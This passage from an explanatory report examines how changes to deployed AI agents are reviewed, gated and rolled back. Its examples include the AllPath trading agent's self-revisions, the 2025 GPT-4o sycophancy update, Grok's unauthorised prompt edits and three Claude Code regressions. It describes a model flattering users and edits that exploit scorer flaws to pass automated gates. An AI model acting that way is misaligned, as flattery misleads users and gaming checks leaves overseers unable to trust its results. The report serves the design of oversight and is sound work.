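| Third version | 90% | 98% |

The first result is expected, since the restored prompt was identical to the original. For the other three, Wang and Qi asked a model to write a prompt that undid the change, without showing it the old one. The outcomes matched those of the original agent 16 percentage points less often than the original agent matched itself, with a 95% interval from 7 to 27 points. The experiment is limited because the three undos were close rewrites of one another, and Wang and Qi tested them on a different set of tasks from the stored copy. The gate had also rejected all three, so the figures show what would have happened if it had let them through.

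A stored copy can become harder to use as later edits accumulate. Suppose the company discovers in March that the short-answer edit was a mistake, after making twelve more edits. Restoring version 41 would throw away all twelve. Deleting only the line about short answers would create a new prompt, which would need testing like any other change. It therefore makes sense to watch an edit most closely before later edits build on it.

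### What a rollback cannot repair

Rolling back a change affects only future conversations. To measure how much a change does while it is live, Wang and Qi ran three approved prompt edits on 50 tasks each. The edits changed the outcomes of 24%, 28% and 24% of the tasks, while rerunning the original agent changed 8%. On average, the edits changed outcomes in about 17 percentage points more of the tasks than the rerun did.

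The average success rate barely moved, because 20 of the 150 task results went from success to failure and 18 went from failure to success. If the support assistant handles 200 cases a day and an edit has a similar effect, the edit will change the outcome for about 240 customers a week. Restoring the old prompt won't change what those customers have already read, or recover a refund that the assistant should not have paid.

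Trying the new version on a small share of conversations limits this damage, but the company then takes longer to learn whether the change works. Suppose the agent normally resolves 60% of cases and version 42 handles 20 of the 200 daily cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop of ten percentage points, the company needs about 210 cases on the new version, which takes ten or eleven days. Detecting a drop of two points would take about 5,200 cases, or nearly nine months. If a program can recognise a fault directly, such as a missing refund deadline, the company doesn't have to wait for enough cases to detect a drop in the resolution rate.

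Other problems take time to appear, however many cases the company collects. In *Self-Improvement Is Release Engineering*, harryfloyd imagines a refund agent that proposes to approve all small refunds automatically. The rule does well on last month's cases because the test measures how quickly the agent clears them. Three weeks after release, customers start disputing more payments through their banks. A ten-day trial would also have missed this. harryfloyd recommends judging a change by what happens weeks later, which in practice means setting a date for a later review when the change goes live.

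If results get worse, the company should be able to return to the earlier version quickly. AllPath limits the value of its agent's orders but exempts orders that close an option position, because closing one reduces risk. Similarly, the company could let any staff member on duty restore version 41, but let only the release manager extend version 42 to more customers. AllPath also has an automatic brake for periods when the agent may revise its strategies without approval. If the account falls too far below its highest value, revisions need a person's consent again until somebody resets the brake. The account never fell that far, so the brake has not been tested in practice.

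### Sorting changes by direction and size

Soni's system lets a change to its safety policy go live automatically if it makes the policy stricter and passes every test. A person must approve any change that makes the policy looser. A fixed rule determines whether a change is stricter or looser, so the proposer can't get a looser change through by describing it as stricter. The system also discards a proposal if the predicted effect doesn't match the measured one. In a demonstration, the system lowered its alert threshold from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59, which produces more alerts, and adopted the change without human approval.

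This works when the worst result of being too strict is inconvenience. For a support assistant, a stricter policy can also do harm. If each automatic edit makes it slightly harder to get a refund, customers may eventually fail to get money the company owes them. Reviewers who get too many alerts may also start to ignore them. Many edits also have no obvious direction. Asking for shorter answers is neither stricter nor looser, so the rule doesn't determine whether that edit needs human review.

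*Infinity Machine* holds back an edit for human review if it raises the score by more than 0.3, while its gate can accept smaller improvements automatically. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a real gain of more than 0.3 should be rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 edits exploit a flaw in the scorer, and 10 of those gain more than 0.3, as do 2 of the other 980. The reviewer will then receive 12 edits, 10 of which are exploits. She can find those 10 without reading all 1,000 edits, but she will not see the other 10 exploits because their gains are too small to trigger a review.

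The Salesforce loop limits the size of the edit instead of the gain. Each weekly cycle can make at most five improvements and change at most 100 lines. It doesn't start until people have merged at least 15 new skills, and it skips the week if its previous proposal is still open. These limits keep each proposal short enough for a reviewer to read and stop the queue from growing, but they don't measure risk, since the short-answer edit is a single line and changes almost every reply.

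These rules address different problems, so a company can combine them. An edit might go live automatically only if the old version is saved, the verifier is strong enough, the edit is short, it leaves permissions alone and its gain is not suspiciously large. An edit that failed any of these tests would go to a person. The company can adjust the limits to match how many proposals its reviewers can read properly.

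### Approving a class of changes in advance

A person can also approve a class of changes before anyone has drafted one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices. Manufacturers normally need a new FDA review before they make a significant change to a device, which is awkward for AI software that they want to retrain on new data. Under a law passed in 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without applying again.

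FDA guidance from December 2024 asks for a plan with three parts. The first lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second is a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the results a change must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect. A change that falls outside the plan or fails its tests doesn't get the exemption.

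The support company could write a similar one-page plan. It might let a program update delivery times in the prompt only if the new times match the carrier's database, every existing test passes, no other text changes and the previous version remains in storage. This differs from treating silence as consent, because a named person has approved a described type of change in advance, under stated conditions. A plan for "improvements to tone" would be much weaker, because the company has no test for whether a particular edit qualifies.

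Changes that each stay within the plan can still add up to something nobody approved. Suppose a plan allows edits that each shorten the average reply by up to 2%. After 30 such edits, replies could be 45% shorter, since 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55. The plan should also limit the total change since the last version a person reviewed, or expire after a fixed number of changes.

The FDA's scheme is a useful model for writing a plan, but it is a legal procedure, not an experiment, so it provides no evidence that such plans prevent harm. It also depends on manufacturers who are legally responsible for their devices and must report serious problems, whereas a company that approves its own plan has nobody outside to enforce it.

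### Whether approval only slows things down

Software engineers have a well-known objection to approval steps, supported by data. Since 2014, DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that is now part of Google, has surveyed people who build and run software. The book *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, covers the first four years of surveys and more than 23,000 responses. Respondents described how their teams worked and estimated how quickly their changes went live, how often they released them, how long they took to recover from a failure and what share of changes caused one.

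Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or change advisory board were slower to release changes and to recover from failures, and their changes failed about as often as other teams'. Teams that used peer review, or had no approval process, did better overall. DORA's 2019 report, based on nearly 1,000 new responses, found that organisations with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in the lowest performance group.

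This would be a reason for the support company not to send the short-answer edit to a monthly meeting of senior managers. The managers would see a summary, probably know little about how customers write, and have dozens of other changes to discuss. Meanwhile, the proposer would draft hundreds more edits, and the company might combine them into one large release, which would make the cause of a problem harder to find.

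The surveys are a weaker argument against review in general. Forsgren and her co-authors recommend that a colleague close to the work review each change and that automated tests detect bad ones. The reviewer in this section's example does roughly that job. She is independent of the program that wrote the edit but close to the assistant's work. She reads paired replies and a one-line difference, knows what customers complain about, and can decide the same day.

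Survey data also can't show that approval boards cause poor performance. A company may set up a board because its systems keep failing, and banks or hospitals may have both more boards and older software. The surveys reached people largely through professional networks, so the respondents were not a random sample. Each respondent described both the approval process and the results, and someone frustrated by one may describe the other more negatively. The figure of 2.6 is also partly circular, because DORA used speed to define the performance groups, and waiting for a board takes time.

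The finding about failures is more interesting, because a board that worked well ought to reduce them. But boards could still be helping despite the lack of correlation if they mostly handle the riskiest changes. The finding also covers failures that somebody noticed and had to fix, such as an outage or a faulty release. An assistant that gradually becomes less helpful probably wouldn't count as a failure in these surveys, yet the company needs a human verdict for that kind of harm.

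The company can examine its own approval step more directly by recording how long each draft waits, what faults the reviewer finds and how many of the planted bad edits she stops. If drafts wait for days and she finds nothing that the automated tests would have missed, the step delays edits without adding protection, and the company should change what she sees or stop sending her that kind of edit.

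## Records from deployed agents: approvals, vetoes and failures

AllPath, the agent that trades shares with simulated money, has one of the few public records of what people did with an agent's proposals. Zhang and Li report what happened to all 119 revisions AllPath proposed to its own strategies between 11 August and 2 October 2026. A person had to approve every revision for the first two and a half weeks, but revisions from the agent's nightly review went live without approval for the next five weeks.

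In the nightly review, a language model studies the day's trades and prices and writes a report. It can't place orders, and it can influence later trading only through notes in its memory or by proposing a revision. A separate program without a language model compares the strategies' rules with live prices every 15 to 60 minutes and acts when a rule's condition is met.

### Six proposals and two vetoes

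In the first period the nightly review produced six proposals. The operator, who is also the paper's first author, approved four and rejected two.

The first proposal fixed a real fault. One strategy bought Nvidia shares in stages, and a stage could go ahead only if the existing holding was below a certain percentage of the account. The limits were written as percentages, such as 12, but the system stored holdings as decimals, so a fifth of the account was 0.2. No holding could reach 12, so the limits did nothing. The agent rewrote them as decimals. A person can approve such a change with some confidence, because once the agent has pointed out the mismatch, anyone can confirm it by reading the file.

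The two rejected proposals were harder to judge. Chip shares had risen, and AllPath's strategies for Nvidia and another chip maker, TSMC, were set to buy only at prices well below the market. The agent proposed buying some shares near the current price and, in one case, also raising the cap on the size of the holding. Both proposals passed every code check and included a coherent reason. The operator rejected them, believing that the rally was part of the chip industry's cycle and that prices would fall back to the planned levels. Neither proposal took that belief into account, and no code check could have applied it.

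So a person can contribute information that the rest of the system lacks, but we don't know whether the information was right. The operator's verdict was a forecast, like the support reviewer's verdict on retention, because it could take months to find out whether the rally was a passing swing. Zhang and Li do not report what the rejected purchases would have earned. The operator also wrote down the reasons on 12 September, more than two weeks after the second veto, and may have remembered them as tidier than they were. AllPath's approval screen has an optional field for a reason. The support company would do better to require a sentence, so that it could check the reason later and give the proposer any fact the proposer had been missing.

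The operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide. The fastest decision took 11 minutes, and the slowest took 80.7 hours, over a weekend. A decision the next morning is usually soon enough for a strategy that the agent revises once a night, but even a short wait can matter for an individual order. According to a note in the agent's memory, order approvals took roughly 20 to 120 minutes, and in that time the price of a volatile share could move past the level that had triggered the order. In one case, a rule to buy below $1,030 led to a purchase at $1,034.

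### Fifty-six revisions without approval

After the operator changed a setting on the evening of 27 August, the nightly review's proposals went live within about two minutes if they passed the code checks. By 2 October, 56 had gone live this way. The checks had blocked none, but they don't test whether a proposal is a good idea.

The agent's 56 revisions covered 20 strategies. It rewrote the stated reason for holding a share in every revision, and changed existing rules in 49 of them. It moved four stop-losses closer to the market price and five further away, so there was no obvious drift towards more or less caution. It also added 19 rules.

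The operator later removed 11 of those 19 rules, a median of eight days after the agent added them. Four of the 11 were copies of a single rule, which the nightly review added to four strategies on 31 August and the operator removed from all four on 8 September. If we count the copies as one rule, the operator removed 8 of 16, which is still half. The median is less reliable, because four of the 11 delays, all eight days long, come from that one decision. The count of removals may also be too low, since the operator had little time to reconsider rules the agent added in late September.

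Zhang and Li describe this as oversight that happens later rather than disappearing. However, requiring approval delayed good revisions by a median of 8.8 hours, while without it, rules that the operator turned out not to want stayed live for a median of eight days, about 22 times as long. Unless revisions are urgent, the delay seems less harmful.

But removing a rule doesn't prove that it was wrong. The operator may have reorganised a strategy for some other reason, and some surviving rules may be bad but unnoticed. The operator never restored the old value of a condition the agent had changed. Those edits may all have been good, or a new number in an old rule may be easier to overlook than a new rule.

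Throughout the second period, revisions that came out of the operator's own chats with the agent still needed approval. Of these 57 revisions, the operator approved 53 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three. That is a much lower rejection rate than two in six, but the operator had probably settled most questions in conversation before a draft existed. The two-in-six rate also comes from very few decisions, and its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 78%.

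### Approved but not running

AllPath's most worrying failure was in its price monitoring, not in the quality of a revision. The program that monitors prices skips any strategy whose status is "draft". For several days, all four of the operator's live strategies had that status, so no stop-loss would have worked if prices had fallen. Every page showed the strategies as normal, and the operator eventually found the problem by hand. Every unmonitored strategy now has a permanent "not monitored" badge, and the screen shows when the program last checked prices.

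Two more incidents came from misleading records. AllPath displayed the time of a purchase as 16:27 on a Monday, when the operator submitted the order, but the purchase happened at 09:34 on Tuesday. In the second period, the broker's system returned a success code without an order number, and AllPath recorded the orders as submitted. This used up five single-use rules on trades that never took place. The operator noticed by reading the journal.

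Zhang and Li catalogue 20 faults and design problems. An independent reviewer told to attack the system found 13 of them before release, and six appeared only in live operation. Zhang and Li argue that a test on past prices would have revealed none of those six, because the faults arose between the agent, the broker's systems and the screens the operator relied on.

The support company could have the same problem if its approval page showed version 42 as released while a failed installation left customers with version 41. Reviewers would then study complaints about version 41 and blame the new prompt. A program could prevent this by recording which version produced each conversation.

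The whole AllPath record comes from one system and one operator, who also helped to interpret it. The money was simulated, and people may be more vigilant, or more inclined to interfere, when they can lose their savings. The two periods came one after the other in different market conditions, so any difference between them may not be due to the approval rule. Zhang and Li can show that these vetoes, removals and faults occurred, and who or what caught them. They make no claims about returns or about whether either arrangement was safer.

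### GPT-4o: good metrics and uneasy testers

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

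According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. An A/B test on a small number of users also went well. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users preferred this version's answers to those of other candidates and were more likely to come back every day.

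OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model before its release, and some of them thought this one felt slightly off. OpenAI says they worried more about tone and style, and that the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one team had found the model too eager to validate users and had opened an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts agree that OpenAI chose to follow the metrics rather than the testers.

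The A/B test recorded human judgements too, so this was not simply a disagreement between people and machines. Users showed whether they liked the answers, while the testers asked whether the model was behaving as it should. The clinicians' verdicts conflicted in a similar way when they preferred models they had rated as less safe. A company therefore has to decide in advance which question matters for each kind of change, or it will tend to follow the verdict with the larger sample.

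At the time, a failed safety test could block a launch, but an objection to the model's personality had no formal power to do so. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour, including personality, as a possible reason to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers.

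The rollback took about 24 hours, and OpenAI edited the system prompt the night before to reduce the harm in the meantime. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those updates included the version OpenAI restored. Restoring an even earlier version would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. The support company should likewise not assume that version 41 is good just because it came before version 42.

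### Grok: a change that skipped review

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes how people who asked about a baseball player's salary or the name of a streaming service received unrelated remarks about a "white genocide" in South Africa. There is little evidence for that claim.

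In a statement about the incident, reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process for prompts. xAI mentioned no test or reviewer's opinion, so as far as outsiders can tell, nobody gave a verdict on the change. It also did not name the person responsible or explain how they got past the review. xAI reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

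xAI then announced three measures. It would publish Grok's prompts, set up a team to monitor answers around the clock, and add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. The first two help people discover a bad change after it goes live. Only the third could prevent one, and how well it works depends on whether the check is a rule that employees must follow or a permission that they don't have.

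Something similar had happened three months earlier. Fortune (2025) reports that somebody had told Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users could already read the prompt, and they noticed the instruction. xAI's Igor Babuschkin attributed it to an employee and said that the company had removed it immediately and that the system was working as it should. The rollback may have worked as it should, but the approval gate had failed to stop an unapproved change.

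The measures of May 2025 also failed to cover code upstream of the chatbot. In July, Grok posted Nazi references after an update to that code, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. The update was live for 16 hours, according to NDTV. It exposed Grok to extremist posts, which the chatbot then imitated, and the code also contained instructions that influenced its replies. The underlying model hadn't changed. A company that protects only its prompt file can miss instructions that reach the model from elsewhere, so the approval gate has to cover everything that adds text to the model's input.

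### Claude Code: three changes that passed

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had tested all three before release. When users complained, the company did not at first reproduce the problems in its own use of the agent or in its tests.

| Change | Evidence before release | Time live |
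|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits | 4 March to 7 April |
| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour | Passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test | 26 March to 10 April |
| Prompt limiting the length of answers | No losses found in several weeks of testing | 16 to 20 April |

The tests of the first change were broadly right in showing a small loss of quality, which Anthropic judged worth accepting for shorter waits. Many users disagreed. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the new default, and the company eventually restored the old one. The tests could not have shown how much quality users would give up for speed, because that depends on what users want.

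The second change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it did so on every later turn, and the agent kept forgetting why it had made earlier edits. Human reviewers and automated checks both missed the bug, which a test can trigger only by leaving a session idle and then continuing it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

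Anthropic later showed the faulty code to its automated reviewer. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but a test on one known bug doesn't show how many others Opus 4.7 would catch or how often it would raise a false alarm.

The third change is much like the support company's short-answer edit. It limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both models tested. The length instruction had affected code quality, at least in combination with other edits to the prompt. The support company should therefore test more than tone, because an assistant that has to be brief might, for example, stop checking the order before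 it answers.

Overlapping releases made the diagnosis harder. The first two changes were both live from 26 March to 7 April and affected different parts of the traffic, so users seemed to be reporting a vague general decline. In early March, Anthropic had also had trouble telling the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback.

Anthropic controlled all three releases, though it doesn't say who approved them. It now plans to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and has built tools that make these changes easier to review. Changes that might reduce quality will go out gradually, after a longer trial. More staff will use exactly the same version as the public.

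### Where each failure lay

A bad change can go live because the verdict was wrong, because people gave the wrong weight to the evidence they had, or because somebody activated the change without a valid verdict. AllPath's unmonitored strategies can also count as the third kind of failure, since the operator had lost track of what was active.

| Case | Main failure | What might have prevented it |
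|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Weight given to the testers' warning | Power for testers to delay a release |
| Grok, May 2025 | Control of activation | Permissions that make review unavoidable |
| AllPath, unmonitored strategies | Control of activation | A display of what is actually running |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | Weight given to speed over quality | A trial that asked users about the trade-off |
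| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Verdict | A test that resumes an idle session |
| Claude Code, shorter answers | Verdict | A wider set of tests |

Sorting these events takes some judgement. The GPT-4o case also involved a poor verdict, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. But OpenAI had a warning before the launch, while Anthropic apparently had none about the deleted reasoning. We also can't tell whether the preventive measures in the last column would have worked, since nobody has rerun these events with them in place.

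Still, the distinction helps a company choose a remedy. Stricter permissions would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because the people who released it were allowed to. A better test would not have stopped the Grok edit if its author could skip testing. Another reviewer might have helped with the deleted reasoning, but several people and programs had already looked at that code, so a test of the situation in which the failure occurred seems more likely to help.

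### What published cases leave out

Most of these accounts exist because users noticed something wrong and the company had to explain it. The public doesn't hear about bad changes that a reviewer stops, bad changes that nobody detects, or warnings that turn out to be mistaken.

This makes it easy to overestimate testers like OpenAI's. Suppose testers object to 20 of 100 updates, and the company releases all 100. Two of those 20 fail publicly, and so does one of the other 80. Anyone who studies only the three failures will find that the testers predicted two of them, but 18 of their 20 objections were false alarms. Blocking those 20 updates would have been worthwhile only if a failure did more than nine times as much harm as a good update did good. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it doesn't report how often the testers had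 misgivings about the others.

Companies also publish successes, but usually choose ones that promote a product. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026), published on Anthropic's own site, describes an agent at the software company Warp that collects people's comments on other agents' work and proposes small edits to those agents' skills. A person reviews and merges the edits. In the main example, a maintainer explained why a bug report should have had a certain label, and the agent proposed an edit that would apply the label in similar cases. The method is sensible, but Segner doesn't say how many proposals people rejected or later undid, so we can't tell whether the final review catches bad edits.

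The essay *Most "self-improving" AI agents don't actually improve* examined nine self-improvement loops in production and found enough disclosed evidence to verify improvement in only two. Its title goes further than that evidence, because the other seven may also work well without public proof. One of the two is an agent that prepares tax returns. At launch, about a quarter of its drafts were at least 75% correct, and six weeks later 86% were. During those six weeks, accountants explained, field by field, why they disagreed with its drafts. Their explanations probably helped a great deal, but there was no version developed without them for comparison, so it is hard to say how much.

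A few research teams give a fuller account, including changes that were rejected or had no notable result. Jiang and colleagues list both the accepted and rejected changes to AskALCF, and they acknowledge that a planned agent for reproducing users' problems on the supercomputers has never run on a live job. AllPath's record includes every revision in its period, whatever the result. Neither record shows how the rejected changes would have turned out. The support company could get some evidence of this by occasionally trying a rejected but harmless edit on a small share of customers, and by recording every objection that a manager overrules and what happened three months later.
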